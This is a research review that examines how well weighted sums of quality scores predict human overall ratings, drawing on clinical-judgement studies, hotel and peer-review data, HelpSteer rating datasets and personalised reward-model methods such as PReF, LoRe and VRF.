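Ganzach (1995), in *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment*, then reanalysed the clinicians' ratings of Meehl's patients. Several versions of the scatter model fitted the ratings better than a weighted sum did, and the departures from linearity were systematic enough to interpret psychologically. He argued that earlier researchers had missed them because they lacked good non-linear models. This is consistent with the unexplained variation in Goldberg's averages, but a weighted sum still accounted for most of what the clinicians did.

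In 1976 John Payne got a more direct view of how people choose by hiding the features of flats on cards and watching which ones people looked up. People comparing two flats tended to examine both fully and trade one feature against another, but when there were more flats, they discarded some after seeing only one or two features and compared the rest in more detail. This screening is non-compensatory, because a flat rejected for its rent stays rejected however quiet it is. Since the number of options affected the rule people used, the same person may weigh two AI responses against each other but screen a list of ten.

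Rules like these can also predict outcomes well. *From Meehl to Fast and Frugal Heuristics (and Back)* reviews research in which simple non-linear heuristics were often more accurate than the statistical formulas Meehl recommended. The fact that a weighted sum predicts well is therefore weak evidence that the judge is adding up criteria.

### What one comparison implies about another

The clinical studies had a few dozen judges. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, used hundreds of thousands of ratings. Their method assumes nothing about the formula except that raising one score never lowers the overall rating. Functions with this property are called *isotonic*.

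They begin with a simple argument about what a weighted sum rules out. Suppose a reader grades answers from 1 to 4 on conciseness and factuality, and let f(1, 2) be the overall rating of an answer with conciseness 1 and factuality 2. If f is a weighted sum and f(1, 2) is higher than f(2, 1), then

w₁ + 2w₂ > 2w₁ + w₂, so w₂ > w₁

Adding 2w₁ + 2w₂ to both sides of w₂ > w₁ gives 2w₁ + 3w₂ > 3w₁ + 2w₂, so f(2, 3) is higher than f(3, 2). A weighted sum therefore implies that a reader who prefers the more factual of two poor answers also prefers the more factual of two better ones. But someone might care mostly about factuality until an answer is reasonably accurate, and then mostly about length.

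An additive utility that applies a curve to each score can represent that reader. Kitch and Shah therefore look for longer patterns of comparisons. On a four-by-four grid of scores, they find one that an isotonic function can satisfy but no model in a much larger family can. The models in this family can apply a different increasing curve to each score, add and multiply the curved scores, and apply another increasing function to the result.

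From this they prove that for some isotonic preferences, even the best model in the family has an average squared error above a fixed constant, however finely the scores are graded. They describe this as equivalent to random guessing up to a constant factor. But the constant in their proof is only 1/18,432 on a scale from 0 to 1, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.7 per cent of the scale. The true worst case may be much larger, but the proof doesn't show that the error is big enough to notice. A similar result shows that additive models can rank a fixed share of all pairs in the wrong order.

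How much this matters in practice depends on people's actual preferences. To estimate them, Kitch and Shah fit an overall rating for every combination of scores, balancing closeness to the data against closeness to some weighted sum. A number λ sets how much closeness to a weighted sum counts. At zero, the function can take any isotonic shape (one where raising a score never lowers the rating), and at infinity it must be a weighted sum. The program tries 20 values of λ and keeps the one that best predicts held-out ratings.

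If preferences are linear, the flexible method is guaranteed to do nearly as well as linear regression. Otherwise, its error shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, but the guaranteed rate is slow. At that rate, ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the error takes eight times as many ratings with three criteria and 64 times as many with six. In simulations with two criteria and a rule like Felix's, linear regression had 1.2 times the error of the flexible method after 50 ratings and more than 13 times after 1,000.

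### Hotel guests

Kitch and Shah first applied the method to Tripadvisor reviews, in which guests rate value, rooms, location, cleanliness, service and sleep quality from 1 to 5 stars and then give an overall rating. They fitted both models to 80 per cent of the reviews and tested them on the rest.

| Reviews | Number | Prediction error, linear | Prediction error, flexible | Reducible error, linear | Reducible error, flexible |
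|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All travellers, 2019 | 332,349 | 0.245 | 0.217 | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Business | 197,031 | 0.209 | 0.192 | 0.031 | 0.014 |
| Couples | 302,894 | 0.176 | 0.161 | 0.026 | 0.012 |
| Families | 371,185 | 0.219 | 0.200 | 0.030 | 0.011 |

*Prediction error* is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual overall ratings. The flexible model lowered it by 8 to 12 per cent. Across all travellers, that reduces the typical error from 0.50 stars to 0.47, which would make little practical difference to a hotel website.

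Most of the error is unavoidable for any model that uses only these six scores, because guests who give identical scores often give different overall ratings. Kitch and Shah estimate the unavoidable part by finding the isotonic function that best fits the test reviews themselves. Subtracting that function's error from a model's error leaves the *reducible error*, which measures how far the model is from the guests' average rule. The flexible model's reducible error was 54 to 69 per cent lower. Because the isotonic function also fits some of the noise in the test reviews, the estimates of both models' reducible errors are probably a little too high, and the percentage improvement a little too low.

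When the other criteria are at 3 stars, the learned curves for service, location and value rise steeply at first and then flatten. Improving service from 1 star to 2 raises the overall rating more than the same improvement in location or value, but going from 4 to 5 on any of the three has almost no effect. One terrible score can therefore lower an otherwise average hotel's overall rating much more than one excellent score can raise it.

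Those curves show that the weighted sum has the wrong form, but an additive utility could still be right. Kitch and Shah compared their method with linear regression and two machine-learning models but not with an additive model, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from curves and how much from interactions.

### Peer reviewers

They found stronger signs of interaction in 75,859 reviews of papers submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference. Reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 4 for soundness, presentation and contribution, and gave it an overall rating of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. Contribution accounted for the largest share, 47 per cent, of the three scores' power to predict the overall rating.

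One more point on a criterion added about 0.4 to the overall rating when the other two scores were 1 or 2, and about 1.2 when they were 3 or 4. The program also selected a λ of zero, the most flexible setting, and the pure weighted sum predicted the held-back reviews worse than any other setting. Kitch and Shah conclude that reviewers don't combine the criteria in a weighted sum.

That is right for the ratings, but the ranking of papers could still be linear. Suppose a reviewer adds up the three scores, and the overall rating triples with every four-point rise in the total. An extra point on one score then raises the rating three times as much when the other two scores are each two points higher, as in the ICLR data, yet the reviewer still ranks papers exactly by their total. The threefold difference would come from how the reviewer uses the rating scale. Finding a true interaction would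 require the earlier test of preferential independence, not just the average effect of an extra point.

Kitch and Shah found a different pattern in 27,857 human reviews from 2024, which they compared with reviews by two older language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. When they held two criteria at 2 or at 3 and varied the third, the human curves were close to straight. GPT-4o's curves flattened when the other scores were 2 and steepened when they were 3. In a separate test on human reviews from 2023, 2024 and 2025, the flexible model reduced prediction error by 1.8, 4.5 and 1.8 per cent, but none of these improvements was statistically significant.

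Straight lines don't rule out an interaction, though, since a product such as soundness × contribution also rises in a straight line with soundness. The conference changed its rating scale from 1, 3, 5, 6 and 8 in 2024 to steps of two in 2026, which could bend or straighten a curve even if reviewers still valued the same things.

### A pooled curve and a single judge

The hotel and ICLR functions describe thousands of people at once, and a pooled function can have a shape that no individual's function has.

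Average ratings can rise in a straight line even when every reviewer uses a cut-off. For example, three reviewers might each ignore soundness until it reaches a threshold, then add 3 points. If their thresholds are 2, 3 and 4, their average rating rises by one point at each step in soundness from 1 to 4. The nearly straight human curves of 2024 are compatible with reviewers like these.

Pooled ratings can also curve when every reviewer uses a weighted sum. Suppose harsh reviewers give only 1s and 2s on the criteria and add 0.4 to the overall rating for each point, while generous reviewers give only 3s and 4s and add 1.2. The pooled data would show the same pattern as the 2026 reviews. This can happen because reviewers supply both the criterion scores and the overall rating. If everyone rated the same options with the same given scores, the average of their weighted sums would itself be a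 weighted sum, so a curved average would prove that at least some people didn't combine the criteria linearly.

Meehl's data meet that condition, because all 29 clinicians saw the same 861 profiles. A second paper titled *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment*, subtitled *Communal Nonlinearity and Nonlinear Accuracy*, uses agreement among judges to look for non-linearity they share. Pooling their judgments makes a shared departure from linearity easier to detect, because individual errors cancel out. But it also cancels departures that differ from person to person, which a personalised AI system would need to account for.

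Individual reviewers differed considerably from the pooled function in the ICLR data. The median review was about 0.8 points away from the rating that its own criterion scores implied, which is twice what an extra criterion point adds to a weak paper's rating. In a simplified model that accepts the papers with the highest average ratings, replacing every reviewer's rating with the implied one would change about 16 per cent of decisions. Kitch and Shah attribute these gaps to differences in how reviewers weigh the criteria, but acknowledge that a reviewer may have a good reason that the three scores leave out, which would mean that the set of criteria is also inadequate.

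Fitting a separate function to each person is hard because flexible models need a lot of data. Kitch and Shah also analysed evaluations of robot designs for NASA, scored for feasibility and novelty. They had only 89 evaluations from people with expertise in both robotics and aerospace, and for these the program returned a pure weighted sum. This result may reflect the small sample more than how the experts judge designs.

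### How people describe their own rules

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a donated kidney and asked them to explain their thinking. Each participant discussed which facts about a patient should matter, then chose between the two patients in each of three pairs. The patient descriptions covered expected years of life gained, number of dependents, obesity, working hours after the transplant, time on the waiting list and serious past crimes.

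Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear transformations. Some considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many. Others cared about waiting time only once it reached five to ten years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live about that long on average. An additive utility function can represent both rules.

A weighted sum can't represent some of the other rules. Two participants said that child dependents mattered only if the children, or the patient, were young, which is an interaction. Another looked first at years of life gained and turned to dependents only if the two patients were close. This last rule can even produce a cycle, which no utility function, linear or not, can represent. Suppose "close" means within three years, and consider patients who would gain 10, 12 and 14 years and have two, one and no dependents. The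 first beats the second and the second beats the third on dependents, but the third beats the first on years gained.

These interviews also provide evidence for weighted sums. Some participants awarded points for each advantage and counted some more heavily. When Keswani and colleagues showed the participants five decision strategies, many said that assigning weights and adding them up was closest to their own. They could say which features counted more, but not by how much.

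Neither kind of statement is conclusive evidence of how people decide. Three choices per person are too few to fit a model, and participants often confused their own strategy with the policy they would recommend. Their choices may also be unstable, since four of the 20 changed an opinion during the interview. Two of the three pairs came from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), in which people repeated kidney decisions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Many of them changed their minds about these pairs, so a single reversal between two pairs is weak evidence of how someone decides.

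A study of heart transplants supports the linear model. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (October 2026) asked each participant roughly 40 questions and fitted a weighted sum to the answers. They also had language models predict choices from the participants' answers and written explanations. None of the language models was more accurate than the weighted sums. If people's explanations revealed important exceptions to their weights, we might have expected the language models to predict more accurately.

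However, Zilberstein and colleagues' participants compared the overall results of allocation policies, such as deaths on the waiting list and fairness, whereas participants in the kidney study answered questions about individual patients. A rule such as "dependents matter only if they are young" has no obvious counterpart when people compare totals for a whole country. The heart study also tested the weighted sum against language models, but a direct comparison with an additive or interacting utility would be more informative.

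### When prediction and understanding part ways

A weighted sum is often good enough to predict how the same people will rate more options of the same kind. Kitch and Shah themselves suggest that linear regression may suffice for predicting overall ratings from noisy data. A weighted sum can also support some conclusions about the judges. In *The weighing of pathological and non-pathological information in clinical judgment*, Ganzach (2000) fitted weighted sums to clinicians' ratings and to the real diagnoses, and found that the clinicians gave too much weight to signs of illness.

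Interpreting the weights is risky when the data cover some combinations of scores better than others. Kitch and Shah prove that regression can then reverse the importance of two criteria, even without noise. Suppose factuality and conciseness are each scored 0 or 1, and a reader values a factual, long answer at 0.25, a false, concise one at 0, and a factual, concise one at 1. If the data contain no false, concise answers, a weighted sum fits perfectly with weights of 0.25 for factuality and 0.75 for conciseness. That sum gives a false, concise answer 0.75, three times the score of a factual, long one.

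Dawes's applicants were a fixed group, but a policy learns to write new answers, such as Ben's concise but false one. Training can therefore create this problem even if the original data were balanced. A policy trained on a weighted sum stops writing answers that are poor on every score, and almost any two rules agree on those answers.

Across all combinations of helpfulness and conciseness, the plain total fitted Felix's preferences fairly well. Suppose training leaves only answers whose two scores add up to 4: (0, 4), (1, 3), (2, 2), (3, 1) and (4, 0). Felix values them at 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0. The plain total is 4 for all five, and no other weighted sum correlates with his preferences either. A test on the original answers would not reveal this, so developers would need to repeat it on the trained policy's answers.

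## How well do weighted sums of quality scores predict ratings of AI responses?

*HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) proposed that a response's helpfulness depends on its correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. About 200 people in the United States rated 37,120 responses from 0 to 4 on each of these qualities and on overall helpfulness. A weighted sum of the four quality ratings, fitted by linear regression, explained 73.0 per cent of the variance in helpfulness.

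Correctness accounts for nearly all of the explained variance. Its correlation with helpfulness was 0.8525, and squaring that shows that correctness alone explains 72.7 per cent of the variance in helpfulness. The other three ratings together added about 0.3 percentage points. Each one's contribution was statistically significant, but even a tiny contribution can be in a dataset this large. The regression is therefore good evidence that people want correct answers, but only weak evidence that they judge answers by adding up several qualities.

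In 2024 Wang and colleagues released HelpSteer2, which contains 21,362 responses from stronger models, rated by about 1,000 people. The table shows how each rating correlated with helpfulness in the two datasets.

| Rating | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 |

In HelpSteer2, correctness alone explains 89 per cent of the variance in helpfulness. Wang and colleagues suggest that correctness matters more than it did in HelpSteer because almost all the newer responses were coherent, with an average coherence score of 3.64 out of 4. The ratings may also be less noisy, since HelpSteer2 had at least three raters per response and HelpSteer had only one.

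The 73 per cent figure is also weak because it pools all the prompts. A regression can score higher by telling easy prompts from hard ones, but a policy has to choose between answers to the same prompt. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) found that differences between prompts accounted for 26 per cent of the variation in helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer's validation data. If that holds for the whole dataset, the regression could be missing as much as 36 per cent of the variation among answers to the same prompt (27 ÷ 74). In HelpSteer2, the share of variation due to differences between prompts was close to zero.

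The extra ratings were still useful for training. In HelpSteer, Wang and colleagues trained a model to write responses with requested levels of each quality. It scored 7.54 on MT Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions with answers graded by GPT-4. Leaving out any one of the five ratings lowered the score to between 6.92 and 7.17.

### Overlapping scores hide different weights

NVIDIA, which developed HelpSteer2, also published weights for combining all five ratings into one reward. It recommends one set for a reward model with 70 billion parameters, in the model card *Llama3 70B SteerLM RM*, and another for a model with 340 billion.

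| Reward model | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.55 | −0.40 |
| 340 billion parameters | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.47 | −0.33 |

Both models learned from the same ratings, yet helpfulness counts for less than half as much in the second. Wang and colleagues searched for the weights that worked best on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model must pick the better of two responses. Verbosity got a negative weight although it correlated slightly positively with helpfulness. This can happen because a weight describes the effect of one score with the others held fixed. If complex answers also tend to be long, for instance, a positive weight on complexity and a negative one on verbosity partly cancel out.

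The difference in the helpfulness weights matters less than it seems to, because helpfulness and correctness are so closely correlated. To see how much correlation hides, take two scores with the same spread and a correlation of ρ. One user gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.8. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the two users' utilities have a correlation of

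r = (0.32 + 0.68ρ) / (0.68 + 0.32ρ)

and the users disagree about a share arccos(r)/π of random pairs of responses, with the angle in radians. The next table applies this to the HelpSteer2 correlations, treating conciseness as verbosity reversed.

| Scores that the two users weigh differently | ρ | Pairs on which they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and correctness | 0.943 | 6.5% |
| Helpfulness and coherence | 0.498 | 21% |
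| Helpfulness and complexity | 0.181 | 30% |
| Helpfulness and conciseness | −0.060 | 36% |

These are approximations, since real grades run from 0 to 4 and most coherence grades are near the top, but the contrast is large. Only six or seven of 100 random pairs would distinguish a user who cares mostly about helpfulness from one who cares mostly about correctness. If both users sometimes make mistakes, a researcher could easily conclude that they want the same thing. When applied to only the published weights for helpfulness and correctness, the same formula gives less than 2 per cent disagreement between the two reward models.

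Testing whether the utility is linear is just as hard, because when two scores rise and fall together, their sum, product and minimum rank almost every pair of responses the same way.

The high correlation between helpfulness and correctness in the original ratings didn't guarantee that both would improve during training. In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues trained a policy with PPO, using their earlier weighted sum of helpfulness, correctness and coherence as the reward, with the largest weight on correctness. The policy's MT Bench score rose from 7.96 to 8.13, but its score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell from 0.603 to 0.563. They suspect that the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions, the format of that test, so the drop may not mean that the policy told more falsehoods in ordinary answers.

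### A single helpfulness score

If correctness adds so little to helpfulness, a developer might need only the helpfulness ratings. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) compared two reward models built on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. The model trained on helpfulness alone scored 93.0 on RewardBench, and the model trained on all five ratings scored 92.4. The helpfulness-only model did better on ordinary chat, safety and reasoning, but worse at telling great responses from good ones, where it scored 84.2 against 85.5.

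The difference is small, but the helpfulness-only model is more practical because nobody has to choose weights for it. Like any single score, it can't represent both Ana's and Ben's preferences. RewardBench doesn't test for that because it labels one response in each pair as better, so a model does well by learning a consensus.

The raters also compared the two responses to each prompt directly, saying which was better and by how much. These preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness grades. But in 45.5 per cent of pairs with equal helpfulness grades, the raters still consistently preferred one response. The scale from 0 to 4 may be too coarse, or the raters may have noticed something that the helpfulness grade didn't capture.

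### What the raters meant by helpfulness

In the ibuprofen example, helpfulness meant how fully an answer addressed the question, whether or not it was true. The HelpSteer2 guidelines describe helpfulness much more broadly, as an "overall quality rating". They also include completeness in correctness, so a response loses points for leaving out something the user asked for. Coherence overlaps with brevity, because repetition lowers the coherence score.

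One example in the guidelines is a yes-or-no question about whether a paragraph about a song contains any religious comments. The answer "No" gets 4 for both helpfulness and correctness. The longer answer "There are no religious comments in the paragraph" also gets 4 for correctness, but only 3 for helpfulness. Raters who followed this example already subtracted points for verbosity when they graded helpfulness.

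Predicting helpfulness from correctness is then partly a matter of predicting a total from one of its parts. The overlap also changes what the weights mean. Suppose that

H = aF + bC + G

where a and b are the amounts of factuality and conciseness that raters count towards helpfulness, and G is everything else they count. A user's weighted sum becomes

w₁G + (w₂ + b·w₁)C + (w₃ + a·w₁)F

A user who sets w₂, the weight on conciseness, to zero still rewards short answers if b is positive. The sum can represent the user's preferences, but w₂ doesn't measure the whole value the user places on conciseness.

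A broad definition of helpfulness can also make a weighted sum work when its weights would otherwise give the wrong ranking. Ben's weights ranked the crisp falsehood about ibuprofen above the correct short answer, 3.4 to 3.2, because the falsehood scored 4 for helpfulness. A HelpSteer2 rater might give it only 1 for helpfulness, since bad medical advice isn't useful. That would lower its total to 2.5, below the correct answer's. The rater's overall judgement would have corrected the ranking without any change to Ben's weights. This helps Ben only because he and the rater agree that a false answer is useless, and someone with a different idea of helpfulness wouldn't benefit.

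### Filtering out disagreement

HelpSteer2's developers wanted reliable ratings, so they removed many that disagreed with each other. The table shows agreement between raters, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
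|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First collection | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| Final dataset | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

Part of the improvement came from clearer guidelines. But Wang and colleagues also kept only the three closest ratings of each response and removed raters who often disagreed with others. They then dropped prompts where the remaining helpfulness grades for either response differed by more than two points. In all, they and their contractor excluded about half of the ratings.

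Suppose three people rate the long ibuprofen answer for helpfulness. Two share Ana's tastes and give it 4, while one shares Ben's and gives it 1. Because the grades differ by more than two points, the procedure adds two more raters, and suppose one shares Ana's tastes and the other Ben's. The grades are now 4, 4, 4, 1 and 1. The final dataset keeps only the three closest, the 4s, so it shows perfect agreement even though two of the five raters disliked the answer.

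HelpSteer2-Preference applied a similar filter to direct comparisons. Agreement rose from 0.489 to 0.843 after Wang and colleagues kept the three closest preferences for each pair and dropped pairs where those three still differed widely. It reached 0.878 when they also dropped pairs with an average preference near zero, 22 per cent of the sample.

This filtering makes sense for a developer who wants one clear training signal, and some of the disagreement surely came from carelessness. But the HelpSteer2 paper acknowledges that differences between raters can also reflect individual preferences. To tell carelessness from preference, researchers would need the same people to rate the same responses again. Otherwise, a test on the filtered data mostly measures how well a weighted sum predicts what people agree on, because the filtering has already removed most of the differences between Ana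 and Ben.

The table also casts doubt on the assumption that everyone would give a response the same scores. Even in the final dataset, agreement on verbosity was only 0.548. Raters are told to judge verbosity by what the user would expect from the prompt, so two people with different expectations can grade the same text differently. Their tastes then affect the score as well as its weight. Low agreement on coherence is less worrying, because kappa tends to be low when nearly every response gets a high grade.

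### The halo effect

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike reported that army officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence, leadership and character were too closely correlated to be separate judgements. Psychologists call this the *halo effect*, in which a general impression influences how people judge each quality. In a 1977 experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed students an interview with a college instructor who had a foreign accent. Students who saw him behave warmly found his accent, looks and mannerisms appealing, while those who saw him behave coldly found them irritating.

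The same person gave all five HelpSteer ratings of a response, so a good or bad impression could have affected them all. That alone can produce an impressive regression. Suppose that a share s of the variance in each rating comes from the general impression and the rest is unrelated to anything else. Four of the ratings would then explain

4s² / (1 + 3s)

of the variance in the fifth. This is 40 per cent if s is 0.5 and 75 per cent if s is 0.8, even though the rater never combined the four qualities to reach the overall rating. The real ratings don't fit this simple model, since verbosity had only a weak correlation with helpfulness. But correctness and helpfulness could share a large halo.

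The agreement figures suggest that a rater's personal deviations on helpfulness and correctness are related. We can treat kappa as the correlation between two raters' grades. If the deviations were unrelated, one rater's grades for helpfulness and correctness could have a correlation of at most √(0.465 × 0.472), or about 0.47, before any filtering. In HelpSteer, which used similar guidelines and one rater per response, the correlation was 0.85. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because the agreement figures come from HelpSteer2.

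Besides a halo effect, a rater's factuality score and overall rating may also move together because raters notice different mistakes. Someone who spots a mistake should give a lower score on both than someone who misses it. In either case, the regression predicts a person's overall rating better because it uses that same person's scores. An alignment method usually can't do this, because its scores come from reward models and are the same for every user. The relevant test is therefore whether one person's overall rating can be predicted from someone else's factuality score.

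### Scores measured from the text

Chen and colleagues came closer to that test by measuring the features of each response from its text. They analysed PRISM, a public dataset unrelated to the training method of the same name. In it, 1,396 people rated 29,347 responses from 1 to 100. Each person saw up to four responses to the same prompt, and the highest and lowest ratings were typically 52 points apart.

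A linear model fitted to the differences between responses to the same prompt explained 19.5 per cent of the variance using only which language model wrote each response and where the response appeared on the screen. Adding seven features designed to match qualities such as factuality and helpfulness raised this to 22.6 per cent. Adding five others instead, including length, formatting and refusal language, raised it to 23.1 per cent. Adding all twelve raised it to 25.6 per cent, far below the 73 per cent in HelpSteer.

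Most of that gap probably isn't due to non-linearity. Text features are crude measures of quality. For example, Chen and colleagues measured factuality by counting numbers and capitalised words, and this count was almost unrelated to how factual people thought a response was. The model also gave everyone the same weights, although whether personal weights would do better is a separate question. A good reward model for factuality could well predict ratings better. We can therefore treat 73 per cent as an overestimate of how well shared scores predict ratings, and 25.6 per cent as an underestimate.

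A stronger model that also used no personal information predicted people's choices on new prompts 1.11 percentage points more accurately than the linear model. Some of that gain may come from how the stronger model was trained, so it is at most modest evidence that the linear form is wrong. The weight on length also varied with the kind of request, which a fixed set of weights can't represent.

Length and formatting might also shape a general impression of a response. Participants tended to see longer responses as more factual, and responses with lists and headings as more helpful and more creative. These associations were weak, but length was more closely related to perceived factuality than the feature designed to measure factuality was. So people who say they value factuality may partly be responding to length.

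### Simulated users and ten judges

*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, October 2025) separated the scores from the overall rating more cleanly, but it used no human raters. Language models acted as ten judges, each with written instructions for scoring one quality from 0 to 4, such as truthfulness, clarity, conciseness or creativity. Another language model then gave an overall rating while playing one of 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive. The researchers kept a fifth of the 2,000 prompts and answers for testing.

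They compared several ways of predicting the overall rating from the judges' scores. R² is the share of variance that the prediction explains.

| Method | What it takes as input | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | All ten scores | 0.578 |
| Additive model with a curve for each score | All ten scores | 0.575 |
| Linear regression | One number | 0.544 |
| Average of the judges, with a fixed scale | All ten scores | 0.498 |
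| Best single judge, with a fixed scale | One score | 0.353 |

The non-linear models did slightly better, but this may not be because preferences are non-linear. The linear regressions didn't choose a weight for each judge. One used the average of the ten scores, which is a weighted sum with ten equal weights, and the regression only adjusted its scale. The other used the score of the best judge. The additive model could both give the judges different weights and transform their scores non-linearly. We can't tell which of these produced its 0.031 advantage, and a regression with ten free weights might have closed most of the gap.

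The neural network could also represent interactions, but it did only 0.003 better than the additive model. With about 400 test answers, a difference that small could easily be chance. The small difference also doesn't rule out interactions for particular characters. Each overall rating came from a character chosen at random, and the models weren't told which one, so opposite interactions for different characters could cancel out.

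When Sprejer and colleagues trained a separate model for each character, R² ranged from 0.442 for the child to 0.693 for the student. They think the difference probably reflects how consistently each character rated responses. The child might also have cared about something none of the judges scored, or combined the scores in an unusual way. We can't tell from a low R² which explanation is right. Predicting the average rating of all 14 characters was easier, with an R² of 0.695 for the additive model and 0.690 for the neural network. Averaging removes differences between users, much as the filtering did in HelpSteer2.

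In the additive model, truthfulness and instruction following were among the most important qualities, and harmlessness, honesty and explanatory depth were the least important. These rankings shouldn't be read as weights, because the researchers measured importance as one minus the p-value for each curve, which reflects the strength of the evidence for an effect, not its size.

All these results depend on simulated people. A language model playing a child may rate answers according to a stereotype of what children like. The judges are language models too, so they may share the characters' ideas about what makes a good answer, which would make the ratings easier to predict. Sprejer and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and recommend checking the results against human ratings.

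### Newer ratings from people

Recent human datasets don't yet provide that check. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) covers a wider range of tasks and languages than its predecessors, but its guidelines keep the same basic design. Raters grade correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then give an overall helpfulness rating and explain it in 2 to 10 sentences. The explanations could reveal qualities that the other grades miss, but the halo effect and the overlapping definitions remain.

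*From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) avoids one kind of overlap by telling raters to ignore correctness. Six people compared pairs of responses to coding prompts on seven qualities, including clarity, tone and fit with the user's way of working, and then gave an overall preference. The study's 72 comparisons are too few to estimate seven weights reliably, let alone curves and interactions. The raters judged on behalf of a described user, so their answers show what they thought that person would want.

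*Play Favorites* (2025) describes human ratings of several qualities and measures agreement on each one separately. To catch inattentive raters, the researchers included responses they had damaged, for instance by reversing the word order within each sentence or pairing a response with the wrong prompt. Similar changes could help measure the halo effect. If researchers scrambled a few sentences without changing any facts and the factuality scores also fell, they would know that raters weren't judging factuality separately from clarity. They could then have one group of people score each quality and another give overall ratings, and compare how well a weighted sum, an additive model and a model with interactions predict those ratings for the same responses.

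## Do personal weights explain how individuals differ?

Most of the rating studies fitted one set of weights to everybody, but a weighted sum is supposed to represent diverse preferences by giving each person their own weights. To test that, researchers need many choices from each person, so they can check whether personal weights predict that person's new choices better than shared weights do.

They also need the right scores. A developer who settles on helpfulness, conciseness and factuality may leave out the very things people disagree about, so several recent methods learn the scores from people's choices instead. They write the utility of user u as

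r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y) = w_u1·φ₁(x, y) + … + w_uK·φ_K(x, y)

Here φ is a learned basis of K scores, and w_u is the user's weight vector. A neural network computes the scores from the prompt and the response, and all users share the same basis.

Personal weights can greatly reduce the data needed to predict people's preferences. If 1,000 people each compared 10,000 pairs of responses, they would make 10 million choices. If six scores are enough, 6,000 weights and 60,000 score differences determine everybody's preferences, so one person's choices help to predict another's. The reduction depends on people's tastes varying in only a few shared ways.

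### Learning the scores and weights together

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, start from a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. An entry is 1 if the user preferred the first response and 0 if they preferred the second. Their method, PReF, uses singular value decomposition to find the few patterns that best reproduce the table, which provide first guesses for the scores and weights. Training then adjusts both to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model, with a penalty that keeps the weights small. Fitting scores and weights at the same time can get stuck in a poor solution, and without the first guesses, results varied much more between training runs.

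For a new user, PReF keeps the scores fixed and estimates only the weights, by ordinary logistic regression. It also selects the questions. After each answer, it finds the combination of scores whose weight is still most uncertain and generates two responses that differ in that combination. Fifteen questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

Most of the tests used simulated users. PReF needs several people's opinions of the same pair of responses, but the participants in PRISM wrote their own prompts, so Shenfeld and colleagues had language models supply 50 preferences for each prompt. They also recruited 28 volunteers, who made 30 comparisons each. The first 15 comparisons determined a volunteer's weights. The other 15 compared a response from GPT-4o with a version personalised using those weights. The volunteers preferred the personalised version 67 per cent of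 the time (95 per cent confidence interval 57.4 to 76.6).

This is close to the direct test that the earlier methods lacked, because people judged new responses generated from their own weights. But they compared those responses only with GPT-4o's default response. If nearly all the volunteers wanted shorter answers than GPT-4o gives, for example, shortening everyone's answers would also have beaten the default. A comparison with responses personalised for a different volunteer would show whether the personal weights mattered.

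*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), short for low-rank reward modeling, builds on an existing reward model. Before scoring a response, such a model turns the text into an embedding, which in this case is a list of 4,096 numbers. LoRe leaves the embedding unchanged and learns a few weighted sums of its numbers, which serve as the shared scores. Each user's weights must be non-negative and sum to 1, and a new user again needs only new weights. Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe predicted 71.0 per cent of choices on PRISM, against 62.5 per cent for a model without personal weights, although it learned from fewer than four comparisons per user.

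Estimating several weights from four comparisons gives imprecise results. Variational reward factorization (VRF), the 2026 method of Lee and colleagues, therefore describes each user with a bell-shaped distribution of possible tastes. A network turns each of the user's comparisons into such a distribution, and VRF combines them so that the more precise ones count for more. Each shared score also has a distribution, and the closer it is to the user's, the larger the user's weight on that score. VRF measures closeness with the Wasserstein distance, which depends on the differences in both centre and width. Computing a new user's weights takes 0.6 milliseconds, compared with 83 to 114 for methods that adjust the weights step by step.

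VRF also makes more cautious predictions when the scores disagree about a pair. If the differences in the scores have a weighted average of m and a weighted variance of v, the predicted probability of choosing the first response is

σ(m / √(1 + πv/8))

Suppose a user gives two scores equal weight. If the first of two responses is one point higher on both scores, VRF predicts that the user chooses it 73 per cent of the time. If it is three points higher on one score and one point lower on the other, the average difference is still one point, but the prediction drops to 65 per cent. In both cases the response with the higher weighted sum is the more likely choice, so VRF ranks responses as a weighted sum would and differs only in its choice probabilities.

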